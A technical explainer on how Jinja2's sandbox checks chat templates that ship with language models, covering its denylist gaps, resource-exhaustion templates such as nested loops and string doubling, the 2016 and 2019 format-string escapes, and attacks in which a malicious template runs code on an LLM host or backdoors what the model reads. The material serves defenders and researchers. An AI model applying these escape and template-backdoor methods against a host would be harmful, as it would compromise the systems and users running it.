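# Jinja2's sandboxed environments, their escapes, and the rendering of chat templates supplied with models

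## Chat templates and why rendering one runs a program

Jinja2 is a template engine for Python. It takes a template, which is text with embedded expressions and statements, evaluates them using supplied data and returns the finished text. The host program is the application that loads the template, passes data to it and receives the result. Web developers have long used Jinja2 for pages and e-mails. Since 2023, language models have also shipped with Jinja2 templates, so a program that loads a downloaded model often runs a template that a stranger wrote. Jinja2's sandbox, a mode for untrusted templates, checks what a template may access and call. Researchers have found several escapes, which are ways for a template to do something the sandbox should forbid.

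### What a chat template does

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the short pieces into which a tokenizer cuts text, so a conversation has to be converted into such a sequence first. *Chat templates*, a page in the documentation of Hugging Face's Transformers library, describes how programs do this. The host program keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (usually user, assistant or system) and content. A method called `apply_chat_template` then turns the list into one sequence, with control tokens that mark where each message begins and who wrote it. These tokens can differ even between models derived from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

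Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, write the usual format of a single turn as

x = b ⊕ r ⊕ m ⊕ e

where ⊕ joins token sequences, b marks the beginning of the turn, r gives the role, m is the message and e marks the end. The chat template is the Jinja2 template that does this joining. For ChatML, a format from OpenAI, three lines are enough:

```jinja
{% for message in messages %}
{{ start + message['role'] + '\n' + message['content'] + end + '\n' }}
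{% endfor %}
```

Here `start` and `end` stand for ChatML's two marker strings, which the real template spells out, and the template is split over three lines only for readability. Percent signs enclose statements, such as the loop, and double braces enclose expressions, whose values go into the output. If the list holds a user message, "Hi there!", and an assistant message, "Nice to meet you!", the loop runs twice and produces a single string: the start marker, the word "user", a line break, "Hi there!", the end marker and another line break, then the same pattern with "assistant" and "Nice to meet you!".

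Most current templates do far more, such as adding tool descriptions when the caller supplies tools, or opening an assistant turn at the end so that the model answers instead of continuing the user's message. *What's in a GGUF*, by the developers of the inference engine NobodyWho, reports that the template that ships with Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and that any chat application therefore has to include an interpreter for a programming language.

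Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the post that introduced the feature, explains that developers had already trained models on very different formats, and that using the wrong format raised no error but made the answers worse. Until then, the library contained the formatting code, with one version per model class, so all LLaMA checkpoints got the same format. The company considered a limited scheme with a prefix and a suffix for each role, but dropped it because several models needed awkward workarounds. Jinja could express every format the company knew of. The change also moved the formatting out of the library and into each model's repository, where users have "the freedom to do weird and wild and wonderful things". The security problem starts with that freedom, because a Jinja2 template is a program, whereas a prefix and a suffix are only data.

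### From template text to running code

Jinja2 translates a template into Python and then runs the Python. The source code of a 3.1 release, which config-ninja's *jinja2.environment* reproduces in full, takes these steps:

1. `parse()` reads the text and builds a syntax tree, with nodes for the loops, the expressions and the stretches of plain text.
2. `_generate()` turns the tree into Python source code.
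3. `_compile()` passes that source to Python's own compiler and gets back a code object.
4. `from_code()` runs the code object with Python's `exec`. This defines a function called `root`, which the template object keeps.
5. `render()` gathers the host program's variables, calls the function with them and joins the strings that come out.

The first four steps happen when the host program loads the template. The fifth happens at every rendering, which for a chat model means whenever the program prepares a conversation for the model. Every step runs in the host program's own process, with access to its memory, files, network connections and any passwords or keys it holds.

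A template author still cannot write arbitrary Python. The template language has no statement that imports a Python module or opens a file, and step 2 only produces code for what the language can express. A template can use the render context, which consists of the variables, functions and filters that the host program makes available. A filter is a function that a template applies to a value with the | sign. Jinja's *API*, the reference page for people who write host programs, gives the example `42|myfilter(23)`, which runs as the ordinary Python call `myfilter(42, 23)`.

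A chat template can reach more than the list of messages and the few functions in its context, because Python objects hold references to other objects.

### What an expression can reach

When a template contains `message.content`, the generated code looks up the attribute `content` through Jinja2's environment object. The Jinja2 source reproduced by config-ninja shows that the ordinary, unsandboxed environment passes the name to Python's `getattr` without checking it and returns the result. Square brackets look for an item first and then for an attribute, also without checking the name, so they can reach the same attributes.

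Python objects have many attributes that no template author needs. Those with double underscores, here called special attributes, expose the object's internals. A harmless expression shows the principle:

```jinja
{{ (42).__class__ }}
```

An ordinary environment renders this as `<class 'int'>`. This is harmless, but the template used a number to reach the class `int`, which the host program never put into the render context.

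Code that reaches a class can also reach its methods. A method written in Python has a `__globals__` attribute containing all the global variables of the module that defined it. These include imported modules and Python's built-in functions. In most programs, some module has imported the standard tools for reading files or starting other programs, and code that reaches that module can call them. The methods of `int` are written in C and have no `__globals__`, so they don't provide this access. But `int`, like every Python class, descends from `object`, and Python lets code move from `object` to the other classes in the process.

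Often the path is even shorter, because the host program itself puts a function into the render context. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026), an essay on template attacks, mentions that chat templates can call `strftime_now()` to get the date. If that function is written in Python, its global variables are one attribute away. *Sandbox*, Jinja's official page on the protected mode, gives an example in which a template receives a function and tries to read `__code__`, the function's compiled code, and the sandbox stops the rendering with a security error.

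So the number of objects in the render context is a poor measure of what a template can access. Python provides these attributes for debuggers and other tools that inspect a running program. Jinja2 cannot remove them, so it can only check each access before allowing it.

### Template injection, with and without a mistake

In a template injection attack, the attacker controls the template itself, not only the data put into it. In web applications, this usually begins with a programming error. For example, a page might greet visitors by name. If the developer writes the template `Hello {{ name }}` and passes the name in as data, a visitor who enters `{{ 7 * 7 }}` sees exactly those characters. If the developer instead pastes the name into the template's text before compiling it, the visitor sees 49. The server has evaluated the visitor's expression, and it would evaluate a harmful one the same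 way. Developers can prevent this by keeping the template fixed and letting users supply only data.

Some applications deliberately let users write templates. Jinja's documentation gives the example of an internal reporting system whose users compose their own e-mails. The operator of such a system can identify these users and decides what data they get.

Chat templates fit neither pattern well. The host program is not making a mistake when it compiles a template from outside, because the model needs that template to work properly. Web developers can fix the problem by not compiling outside text, but the host program can't. Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site may have written the template.

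Two vulnerabilities show what can happen when a host program renders such a template without a sandbox. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the first, CVE-2024-34359 in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to the inference engine llama.cpp, as remote code execution through unsandboxed rendering, serious but "addressable through sandboxing". Elliott gives its severity score as 9.7 out of 10. He also reports a similar flaw from 2026, CVE-2026-5760 in the inference server SGLang, which let an attacker take over the server with a single request and no login once it had loaded a malicious model file.

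### Where the template is stored and who can change it

A Transformers repository stores the template either in a field of `tokenizer_config.json` or in its own file, `chat_template.jinja`. Templates are also commonly stored in GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one binary file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, defines a metadata entry called `tokenizer.chat_template`, a string that holds a Jinja template. The two Transformers files can be opened in a text editor, but the GGUF entry is inside a file of several gigabytes. Elliott warns that a repository's web page can display a clean template while the file for download contains a different one.

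The original developer normally writes the first version of a model's chat template, but outsiders can propose one too. In 2023, Hugging Face encouraged users to add missing templates to other people's models by pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

For GGUF files, the people who convert and re-upload models matter more than the developers do. Developers typically release a model at full numerical precision. Volunteers then produce quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. Replacing a template is easy because a standard tool, documented in Debian Linux's manual pages, copies a GGUF file with new metadata and has an option for setting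 the template. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who needs only to edit the template and publish the result, without changing the model's weights.

Third parties already edit templates often, mostly for innocent reasons such as a bug in an engine or missing support for tools. ggufdoctor, a program that checks the templates in GGUF files, comes with a survey from 3 September 2026 of the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two per publisher. For 185 of them, the template could be compared with the source model's. The two produced different prompts in 26 cases (14.1%), 20 of which differed on conversations that involve tools. One of the 26 was an official Qwen release of Qwen's own model. Another 130 repositories could not be compared because they named no source model, or one that no longer exists on the site. The survey did not look for attacks and is not evidence of any,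 but its figures suggest that a changed template would not stand out.

Some servers also accept a template as part of a request, so anyone who can reach them over the network can supply one. vLLM, a widely used inference server, has an option to trust these templates, which is off by default according to its documentation. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025), an advisory dated 7 October 2025, concerns servers that accepted templates through two request parameters. The second, `chat_template_kwargs`, was meant for extra settings, but a sender could put a whole template inside it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026). The recorded harm was denial of service by a template that used up the server's processor time or memory.

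llama.cpp renders GGUF templates with its own C++ engine, where Python's special attributes do not exist. ggufdoctor includes this engine for comparison. The danger described above applies to host programs that render templates with Jinja2 itself, as Transformers does.

### The question

The two basic ways to restrict a template are a denylist, which permits everything except the items on it, and an allowlist, which permits only the items on it. For a chat template, a denylist might name `__globals__` and a few dozen other attributes, while an allowlist might name `role`, `content` and little else. An omission from an allowlist gets noticed because it breaks legitimate templates, whereas an attacker can exploit an omission from a denylist without anyone noticing. Jinja2's sandbox is closer to a denylist, since by default it refuses names that start with an underscore and certain internal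 attributes, and allows most others.

A program that loads a stranger's model usually has to render the chat template supplied with it, and in Python it does so inside its own process. Is a sandbox in that same process secure enough for this?

One view is that Jinja2's sandbox is adequate, provided the host program keeps Jinja2 up to date, puts little into the render context, and limits processor time and memory. A second view is that no filter inside Python can be made reliable because the language offers too many routes to its internals, so templates should be rendered in a separate process or in an engine that lacks those routes. A third view is that the sandbox guards against the wrong thing, since a template can do serious harm without any escape, just by changing the text the model reads.

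## How the two sandboxed environments check attributes and calls

Jinja2's sandbox consists of two Python classes. `SandboxedEnvironment` checks which attributes a template reads and which objects it calls. `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` does the same, and also tries to stop templates from changing lists, dictionaries and a few other collections. Jinja 3.1.6 defines both in `sandbox.py`, a file of about 440 lines. Both classes run their checks during rendering, when the template reads an attribute or calls an object, rather than searching the template's text for suspicious words.

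### How the checks get into the generated code

Jinja2 turns a template into Python code, and the calls to the checks are part of that code. Where a template has a dot between two names, Jinja's compiler writes a call to the environment's `getattr` method instead of a plain Python attribute access. Square brackets become a call to `getitem`, and in a sandboxed environment a function call becomes a call to `call`. Here are some template expressions on the left, with the resulting Python, simplified, on the right:

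```
message.content        environment.getattr(message, 'content')
message['content']     environment.getitem(message, 'content')
strftime_now('%Y')     environment.call(context, strftime_now, '%Y')
messages[1:]           messages[1:]
content|trim           trim(content)
```

`SandboxedEnvironment` replaces the ordinary environment's unchecked `getattr` and `getitem` with versions that apply the sandbox's rules. Ordinary templates don't send function calls through the environment, so the class also sets `sandboxed = True`, which makes the compiler write calls in the form shown above.

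The checks run during rendering, so they apply to the finished name, however the template produced it. For example, the `~` operator joins strings, so `(42)['__cla' ~ 'ss__']` looks up `__class__`. A scanner that searched the template's text for that name would miss it, but `getitem` receives the complete name and rejects it.

Slices such as `messages[1:]`, loops and output go straight to Python without a sandbox check. Loops iterate over whatever object the template gives them, and the generated code passes each output value to Python's `str`. This is harmless with lists, dictionaries and strings, but may not be with other objects. If the host program passes an open text file to a template, the template can loop over it and print every line. If the program passes an object that stores a key in `_key` and includes the key in its printed form, the template can't read `_key` but can reveal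 the key by printing the object.

Filters bypass `call` because the generated code calls the filter's function directly. A template can only use filters that Jinja2 or the host program has registered, and any other name causes an error. Some filters read attributes themselves. For example, `users|sort(attribute="address.city")` sorts users by city. The filter splits the attribute name at the dot and passes each part to `environment.getitem`, so the sandbox's usual rules apply. `unique`, `min` and `max` work the same way. The `|attr` filter reads a single attribute by name, and in version 3.1.6 the sandbox checks that too. In Jinja's *test_security.py*, a template that uses `|attr` to get and call a class's `__subclasses__` method raises a security error.

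The template language also restricts assignment. Jinja2 rejects a loop such as `{% for item.attribute in seq %}`, which would overwrite an attribute of `item`. `set` statements can assign attributes only on namespace objects, which templates create to hold their own variables. A template therefore normally has to call a function or method to change the host program's data.

### The rule for attributes

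The sandbox's `getattr` method takes an object and a name and does the following:

1. It reads the attribute with Python's own `getattr`.
2. If the object has no such attribute, it tries the name as an item, as in `obj[name]`. It returns the item, or an undefined value if there is none.
3. If the attribute is a string's `format` or `format_map` method, it returns a protected replacement.
4. For any other attribute, it calls `is_safe_attribute` and returns the value if the result is true.
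5. If the result is false, it returns a special undefined object in place of the value.

The method reads the attribute before it checks the name. This usually doesn't matter, since the template never gets a forbidden value, but some attributes are Python properties, which run a function when read. If an object had a property called `_reset` that deleted some data, a template that read `_reset` would get nothing back but still cause the deletion.

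The rule in `is_safe_attribute` is one line long:

```python
return not (attr.startswith("_") or is_internal_attribute(obj, attr))
```

The underscore test covers every special attribute, such as `__class__` and `__globals__`, and also names with a single underscore, which Python programmers use for private attributes. `is_internal_attribute` adds names that don't start with an underscore but still expose Python's internals. Which names it refuses depends on the type of object:

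| Object | Forbidden names | What they expose |
|---|---|---|
| Class | `mro` | A method that lists the class's ancestors, up to `object` |
| Frame | All | The local and global variables of a function call |
| Traceback | All | The frames that an exception passed through |
| Code object | All | A function's compiled code, with its constants and names |
| Generator | `gi_frame`, `gi_code` | The generator's frame and code |
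| Coroutine | `cr_frame`, `cr_code` | The coroutine's frame and code |
| Asynchronous generator | `ag_frame`, `ag_code` | The asynchronous generator's frame and code |
| Function or method | None | |

Frames are the most dangerous of these. A frame's `f_globals` attribute holds the same dictionary of global variables as a function's `__globals__`, but its name doesn't start with an underscore. Generators and coroutines keep a frame so that they can pause and resume. The sandbox blocks the attributes that lead to that frame, and it blocks every attribute of a frame in case a template obtains one another way.

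The file still has lists of forbidden attributes for functions and methods, but both are empty. In Python 2, functions had attributes such as `func_code` and `func_globals`, with no leading underscore. Python 3 calls them `__code__` and `__globals__`, so the underscore test catches them, and Jinja2 dropped support for Python 2 in version 3.0. Jinja's sandbox documentation still describes `is_internal_attribute` as returning true for `func_code`, but it now returns false. This is harmless because Python 3 functions have no such attribute.

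`is_internal_attribute` ends by checking whether the name starts with two underscores. This check is redundant inside `is_safe_attribute`, but host programs can replace `is_safe_attribute` with their own rule. A replacement that relied only on `is_internal_attribute` would still block special attributes but would allow private names that start with a single underscore.

Every other attribute passes. If a host program gives a template a `user` object with the attributes `name`, `password_hash` and `database`, the template can read all three, because none of the names starts with an underscore. It can then read any attribute of `database` whose name doesn't start with an underscore, and do the same with each object it reaches.

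A developer could override `is_safe_attribute` to build an allowlist that permits only `name`. But the override can't block dictionary items or the replacements for `format` and `format_map`, because `getattr` returns these without calling `is_safe_attribute`.

### Items have no check of their own

For square brackets, `getitem` works in the opposite order. It tries `obj[argument]` first and returns the value immediately if that succeeds. If the lookup fails and the argument is a string, it looks for an attribute of that name and applies the checks described above.

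The underscore rule therefore doesn't protect dictionary keys. Suppose that the host program passes this dictionary to a template as `config`:

```python
{"model": "demo", "_token": "abc"}
```

Both `{{ config['_token'] }}` and `{{ config._token }}` print `abc`. The second works because a dictionary has no `_token` attribute, so `getattr` falls back to the item. A developer who knows the sandbox hides names with underscores might expect it to hide this key too.

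Chat templates normally use this unchecked path because each message is a dictionary. Neither `message['role']` nor `message.role` reaches `is_safe_attribute`. Skipping the check is reasonable because the host program chose to put those items in the dictionary.

The disadvantage is that a single missed attribute access can be enough for a full escape. A function's `__globals__` is an ordinary dictionary. The sandbox blocks access to it, but if a template obtained it through some oversight, `getitem` would return any entry. Many entries are modules, and most functions in a module have names that don't start with an underscore, so the template could read them and, under the rule for calls, call them.

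### Calls

The `call` method receives an object to call and its arguments. It passes the object to `is_safe_callable`, which checks the attributes `unsafe_callable` and `alters_data`. If either is set, `call` raises `SecurityError`, the sandbox's own exception. Otherwise it calls the object with whatever arguments the template supplied.

Developers set the `unsafe_callable` mark by putting the decorator `@unsafe` above a function or method. Jinja's tests use a class with two methods, `bar` and `foo`, and only `foo` has the decorator. A template can call `bar` and get 23, but calling `foo` raises a `SecurityError`. The `alters_data` mark comes from Django, a Python web framework, where it marks methods that templates shouldn't call because they change data.

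The check for calls is a denylist that the host program has to fill in. Until it does, a template can call anything it can reach. Python's `open`, for example, has neither of the marks that block a call, so if the host program put `open` into the render context, templates could use it to read and write files.

Templates can still run a marked function if the host program registers it as a filter, because filters bypass `call`.

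### What happens after a refusal

The sandbox stops rendering immediately when it refuses a call, but not when it refuses an attribute. When `is_safe_attribute` returns false, `getattr` calls `unsafe_undefined`, which creates the placeholder that Jinja2 uses for missing variables, but with `SecurityError` as its exception instead of `UndefinedError`. By default, the placeholder prints as an empty string and raises its exception if the template tries to call it or read an ordinary attribute from it. The error message names the refused attribute and the type of object it was on.

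The example in the documentation that Jinja ships with version 3.1.6 shows the delay. The host program passes a short function as `func`, and the template is `{{ func.__code__.co_code }}`. `__code__` is the function's code object, and `co_code` is the compiled code as raw bytes. The template becomes two nested calls:

```python
environment.getattr(environment.getattr(func, '__code__'), 'co_code')
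```

The rendering then goes as follows:

1. The inner call reads `func.__code__` and gets the code object.
2. The value isn't a string's formatting method, so the inner call passes the name to `is_safe_attribute`.
3. The name starts with an underscore, so `is_safe_attribute` returns false.
4. The inner call discards the code object and returns the placeholder.
5. The outer call asks the placeholder for `co_code`, and the placeholder raises the `SecurityError`.

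The error message names `__code__`, although the exception arises one step later, at `co_code`. The template never obtains a real code object, but if it did, the sandbox would still refuse `co_code`, because it refuses every attribute of code objects.

If the template had been just `{{ func.__code__ }}`, it would have rendered as an empty string without an exception. In Jinja's own test, reading `__class__` on the number 42 gives an empty string, and continuing to `__subclasses__()` raises the `SecurityError`. A host program that logs security errors will therefore miss a template that reads a forbidden attribute and only prints the result. An empty result doesn't prove an attack, because missing variables also render as empty strings.

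### Format strings

When Python's `format` method fills in a string such as `"Hello {0.name}"`, it reads `name` with Python's own attribute lookup, which bypasses the sandbox's checks. The escapes of 2016 and 2019 used this, so the sandbox now replaces the method.

`wrap_str_format` checks each attribute that `getattr` or `getitem` finds. If the value is a string's `format` or `format_map` method, the template receives a new function in its place, whether it calls the function immediately, stores it in a variable or passes it to a filter. An earlier version replaced the method only when the template called it, which left a gap that Jinja2 closed in December 2024.

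The new function uses `SandboxedFormatter`, a subclass of Python's standard `Formatter`. It changes only `get_field`, the method that finds the value for a pair of braces. The new version calls the environment's `getattr` for each dot in the field and the environment's `getitem` for each pair of square brackets, so the rules for expressions also apply inside format strings.

One of Jinja's tests asks for the class of a number in this way:

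```jinja
{{ "a{0.__class__}b".format(42) }}
```

The result is `ab`, which comes about like this:

1. The template asks the string for `format`, and `getattr` finds Python's method.
2. `wrap_str_format` recognizes the method, and `getattr` returns the new function.
3. `call` finds neither of the two marks on the function and calls it with 42.
4. The formatter divides the string into the text `a`, the field `0.__class__` and the text `b`.
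5. `get_field` splits the field into argument 0, which is 42, and the attribute `__class__`.
6. It calls `environment.getattr(42, '__class__')`, which refuses the name and returns the placeholder.
7. The placeholder becomes an empty string, so only the two letters remain.

As with direct access, the placeholder raises no error. If it accessed another attribute after `__class__`, it would raise a `SecurityError`.

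`format_map`, which takes its values from a single dictionary, goes through the same formatter. For strings that Jinja2 has marked as safe HTML, the sandbox uses a version of the formatter that still escapes HTML characters in the inserted values.

Format strings behave slightly differently in the sandbox than in plain Python. `"a{0.foo}b".format({"foo": 42})` raises an error in Python because a dictionary has no attribute `foo`. In the sandbox, the result is `a42b` because the sandbox's `getattr` falls back to the dictionary's items.

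Jinja2 also has a `format` filter, which uses an older style with percent signs, as in `'list-%d'|format(5)`. Fields in that style can't read attributes, so the filter needs no special formatter.

### What the immutable environment adds

In the basic sandbox, a template can change the data it receives. `{{ messages.pop() }}` removes the last message from the list and prints it. If the host program uses the same list for the next turn of the conversation, that message is gone.

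`ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` is meant to prevent this. It replaces only `is_safe_attribute`, which first applies the basic rule and then calls a function named `modifies_known_mutable`. That function has four lists of method names:

| Type of collection | Forbidden methods |
|---|---|
| Mutable sets | `add`, `clear`, `difference_update`, `discard`, `pop`, `remove`, `symmetric_difference_update`, `update` |
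| Mutable mappings, such as dictionaries | `clear`, `pop`, `popitem`, `setdefault`, `update` |
| Mutable sequences, such as lists | `append`, `clear`, `extend`, `insert`, `pop`, `remove`, `reverse`, `sort` |
| Deques (lists designed for changes at both ends) | `append`, `appendleft`, `clear`, `extend`, `extendleft`, `pop`, `popleft`, `remove`, `rotate` |

When a template accesses `messages.pop`, it now gets the placeholder, and calling that raises a `SecurityError`. Templates can still make changed copies, such as `messages[1:]`, because this doesn't alter the original list.

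The list for sets lacks `intersection_update`, which removes every element that isn't also in another collection, so a template can still empty a set. The list for deques has no effect. `modifies_known_mutable` checks the four types in the order of the table and uses the list for the first type that matches. Python counts a deque as a mutable sequence, so the function always uses the list for sequences instead. Templates can therefore still call `appendleft`, `extendleft`, `popleft` and `rotate`.

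Neither gap lets a template run arbitrary code. Neither matters much for chat templates, which mostly handle lists and dictionaries, because the denylist covers all the ordinary methods that modify those two types. But the gaps show how an omission from a denylist can go unnoticed. Jinja's tests of the immutable environment try three list methods and one dictionary method, but no set or deque methods.

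Objects outside the four types get no extra protection, because `modifies_known_mutable` returns false for them. If the host program passes an `account` object with a `close` method, a template can close the account. A template can also sort a NumPy array in place, since Python doesn't count the array as a mutable sequence. If a custom class does belong to one of the four types, the environment blocks only the listed names, so a template could still call a `save` method on a custom dictionary class. Templates can also call functions in the render context that change data. "Immutable" describes only how the environment treats a few built-in types, and the host program has to protect everything else, for example with `@unsafe`.

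### Limits on loops and operators

Both environments replace Python's `range` function with `safe_range`, which raises an `OverflowError` if a range has more than 100,000 items. The limit applies to the number of items, not their size, so `range(0, 1000000000, 10000)` is allowed because it has exactly 100,000 items. The exception isn't a `SecurityError`, so a host program that catches only security errors won't catch it.

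The limit applies to each range separately. This template stays within it:

```jinja
{% for i in range(100000) %}{% for j in range(100000) %}x{% endfor %}{% endfor %}
```

The outer loop runs 100,000 times. Each time, the template creates a new inner range, which `safe_range` accepts because it too has 100,000 items. Nothing adds up the total, which is

100,000 × 100,000 = 10,000,000,000

or 10 billion steps. At an assumed 10 million steps a second, the loops would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. They would also produce 10 billion letters, about 10 gigabytes of text, which `render()` tries to hold in memory. In general, k nested loops allow 100,000^k steps. With three loops that's 10^15, which would take about three years at the same speed. The limit stops a careless `range(1000000000)`, but it doesn't limit how long a template runs.

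A template can use a lot of memory without calling `range`. `{{ 'x' * 1000000000 }}` creates a string of a billion characters. A format string can do the same by specifying a field a billion characters wide, since `SandboxedFormatter` leaves width handling to Python. The compiler evaluates constant expressions where it can, so the multiplication may use up the memory while the host program is still loading the template, before a time limit that covers only rendering would start.

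The sandbox has an optional feature called operator interception that could help here. Normally the compiler writes operators such as `+` and `*` directly into the Python code, which is faster but means they bypass `call`. For example, if an object in the render context defines its own behaviour for `/`, a template can trigger it regardless of how the object's methods are marked. According to Jinja's documentation, the Python interpreter handles operators, and an operator may not correspond to exactly one method.

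A host program can intercept operators by listing them in two sets, `intercepted_binops` and `intercepted_unops`, which are empty by default. The compiler then replaces each listed operator with a call to `call_binop` or `call_unop`, where the host program can refuse the operation or check the size of the numbers first. This works for seven binary operators (`+`, `-`, `*`, `/`, `//`, `%` and `**`) and for unary `+` and `-`.

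Replacing an operator's function has no effect unless the operator is in `intercepted_binops` when the template is compiled. One of Jinja's tests replaces the function for `+` with one that always raises an error, and `1 + 2` still gives 3. The error appears only after the test adds `+` to `intercepted_binops` and compiles the template again.

The documentation's example, which disables the power operator, `**`, contains a mistake. For any other operator, it passes an extra `self` argument to the parent class's `call_binop`, which would raise a `TypeError`. That line never runs because the example intercepts only `**`. But if a developer copied the class and added `*` to the set of intercepted operators, every multiplication in a template would fail.

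Interception doesn't cover `~`, the operator that joins strings. The statement `{% set s = s ~ s %}` doubles the length of `s`, so repeating it 30 times turns one character into 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. The host program needs controls outside Jinja2 to limit time and memory reliably, as the maintainers advise.

### What kind of list each check uses

The sandbox combines an allowlist with denylists. The allowlist limits a template to naming the variables, functions and filters that Jinja2 or the host program has made available. Denylists then restrict which attributes the template can read and which objects it can call.

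| What the template does | Where the check is | Kind of list |
|---|---|---|
| Names a variable or function | Render context | Allowlist: what Jinja2 and the host program provide |
| Uses a filter | Compiler | Allowlist: registered filters |
| Reads an attribute | `getattr` and `getitem`, through `is_safe_attribute` | Denylist: names that start with an underscore, and certain names on internal types |
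| Reads an existing item | No check | None |
| Takes a slice, runs a loop or prints a value | No check | None |
| Calls a function or method | `call`, through `is_safe_callable` | Denylist: objects marked `unsafe_callable` or `alters_data` |
| Fills in a format string | `wrap_str_format` and `SandboxedFormatter` | The same rules as for attributes and items |
| Changes a built-in collection | `is_safe_attribute`, only in `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` | Denylist: method names for four types of collection |
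| Creates a range | `safe_range` | No list, but a limit of 100,000 items |
| Uses an arithmetic operator | `call_binop` and `call_unop`, only if the host program turns them on | Denylist: empty by default |

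## The escapes through string formatting in 2016 and 2019

The first two escapes used format strings to read forbidden attributes, rather than relying on an omission from the list of those attributes. Until December 2016, the sandbox checked the attributes that a template read directly but not those it read through a format string. Version 2.8.1 of Jinja2 fixed this for the `format` method, but `format_map`, which does the same job, was not fixed until version 2.10.1 in April 2019.

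### The lookup language inside a format string

Python programmers originally filled in strings with the `%` operator. Talin (2006), in *PEP 3101*, the design document for a replacement, proposed the `format` method and its fields in braces, which Python has had since version 2.6. For example:

```python
"{0.name} lives in {0.address[city]}".format(user)
```

The second field reads the attribute `address` of the first argument, `user`, then takes the item `city` from it. A field can chain many such steps, but it can't do arithmetic or call a function.

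An early draft of the proposal banned names that start with an underscore, which is also the main rule in Jinja2's sandbox. Talin dropped the ban because programmers find it useful to print private attributes when debugging. Some developers wanted to remove attribute and item access, but others lobbied to keep it so they could pass in one large dictionary and pick out its entries inside the format string.

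The main advice in the proposal's security section is never to use format strings from an untrusted source. Failing that, the proposal relies on fields being limited to operations that rarely have side effects, such as reading an attribute. But reading an attribute can still expose a secret, such as a password.

### The escape of 2016

Armin Ronacher, who created Jinja2, explained the problem in a blog post on the day of the fix. The harmless example in Ronacher's *Be Careful with Python’s New-Style String Format* (2016) looks like this as a template:

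```jinja
{{ "class of {0} is {0.__class__}".format(42) }}
```

Before version 2.8.1, the sandbox checked the template at two points. It allowed the template to read the string's `format` attribute because the name doesn't start with an underscore, and it allowed the call with the number 42 because the method wasn't marked as unsafe. It treated `{0.__class__}` as ordinary text. Python's own formatting code then split the string into fields and read `__class__` without going through the environment's `getattr`. The result was `class of 42 is <class 'int'>`, although the same sandbox would have rendered `{{ (42).__class__ }}` as an empty string.

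Olivier Dony discovered the flaw, according to *Jinja2 vulnerabilities* (Deslauriers, 2019), a security notice for the Linux distribution Ubuntu. Ronacher's post gives no details of the discovery except that the issue had come up as a way to bypass the sandbox. Ronacher admits that he had not understood its severity "until earlier today" and published the post mainly to warn other Python programmers, since any program that formats an untrusted string has the same problem. Jinja's release notes, *Changes*, mention sandboxed environments as early as July 2011, so the flaw was at least five years old when the post appeared.

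Ronacher described the flaw as a way to retrieve information, which fits what a format string can do. Its fields read values but don't call them, and the result is always text. A template could therefore output the text form of a hidden object, but it couldn't get the object itself or call its methods.

How much an attacker could learn through a template depended on the values passed to it. Ronacher considers a program "somewhat safe" as long as it passes in only objects implemented in C, such as numbers, because an attacker then learns little more than the name of a class. Objects implemented in Python are riskier. In his post, Ronacher imagines a web application that lets users format a logged event and keeps its secret key in a global settings dictionary. A format string can go from the event to its constructor, from the constructor to the global variables of the module that defined it,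 and from there to the settings and the key. Each step only reads a value, so the attacker doesn't need to call a function.

If chat templates had existed in 2016, many would have been in the riskier situation, because host programs pass them functions such as `strftime_now` as well as the messages.

### How version 2.8.1 closed it

Jinja2 couldn't insert its checks into Python's built-in method, which is written in C. The fix, Ronacher's *SECURITY: support sandboxing in format expressions* (2016), therefore introduced `SandboxedFormatter`, which applies the sandbox's rules to every field. The sandbox now runs this formatter when a template calls a string's `format` method, so the example above gives `class of 42 is ` with nothing after it.

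The blog post includes a similar formatter for programs that don't use Jinja2. It refuses names that start with an underscore, and Ronacher warns that a complete version would need to block more. Jinja2's formatter uses the sandbox's own `is_safe_attribute` check, so if a host program makes that check stricter, the change also applies to format strings.

The patch also had to change the compiler, which evaluates some constant expressions in advance. In the example, both the string and the number 42 are constants, so the compiler could have called `format` without going through the sandbox's `call` method. Ronacher therefore stopped the compiler from evaluating calls in advance when the environment is sandboxed.

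The fix also depended on Python's internals in two other ways. It splits a field into its steps with an undocumented Python function that has moved between releases and, according to a comment in the patch, "really is not a public API". The patch also added the frames of coroutines and asynchronous generators to the forbidden attributes, but a typing error, `attri` for `attr`, made the check for asynchronous generators crash. The crash was not a security hole, because it revealed nothing to the template. Version 2.9, released nine days later, corrected a runtime error in that check, according to Jinja.

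### The same job under another name

Python 3 has a second formatting method, `format_map`, whose fields use the same syntax and can read the same attributes:

```jinja
{{ "a{x.__class__}b".format_map({"x": 42}) }}
```

The 2016 fix identified the dangerous method by the exact name `format`. The sandbox therefore treated a call to `format_map` like any other function call, and Python's unchecked formatting code ran again. Jinja's tests at the time missed the problem because they tried `__class__` in `format`, with both ordinary strings and strings marked as safe HTML, but never called `format_map`.

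Ubuntu's notice credits Brian Welch with the discovery. The fix came out in version 2.10.1 on 6 April 2019, two years and three months after the first one. GitLab's *CVE-2019-10906* (2019) says that the developers had "overlooked" `format_map`, the less common method. The central change in Ronacher's *CVE-2019-10906_sandbox_str.format_map.patch* (2019) adds one name to a comparison, and most of the remaining code handles the different way `format_map` receives its values. The formatter from 2016 needed no changes. With the patch, the template above renders as `ab`.

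An allowlist of string methods would have blocked `format_map` until somebody asked for it to be allowed. Programs on Python 2 avoided the 2019 flaw by luck, because Python 2 strings have no `format_map` method. For that reason, Red Hat's *CVE-2019-10906* lists several of the company's products as unaffected.

### Late records and slow updates

Software distributors and vulnerability scanners track flaws by their CVE entries, which are numbered public records. The official description of the 2016 flaw, CVE-2016-10745, is "In Pallets Jinja before 2.8.1, str.format allows a sandbox escape". Pallets is the group that maintains Jinja2. The description of the 2019 flaw, CVE-2019-10906, is almost identical but has `str.format_map` and version 2.10.1 instead.

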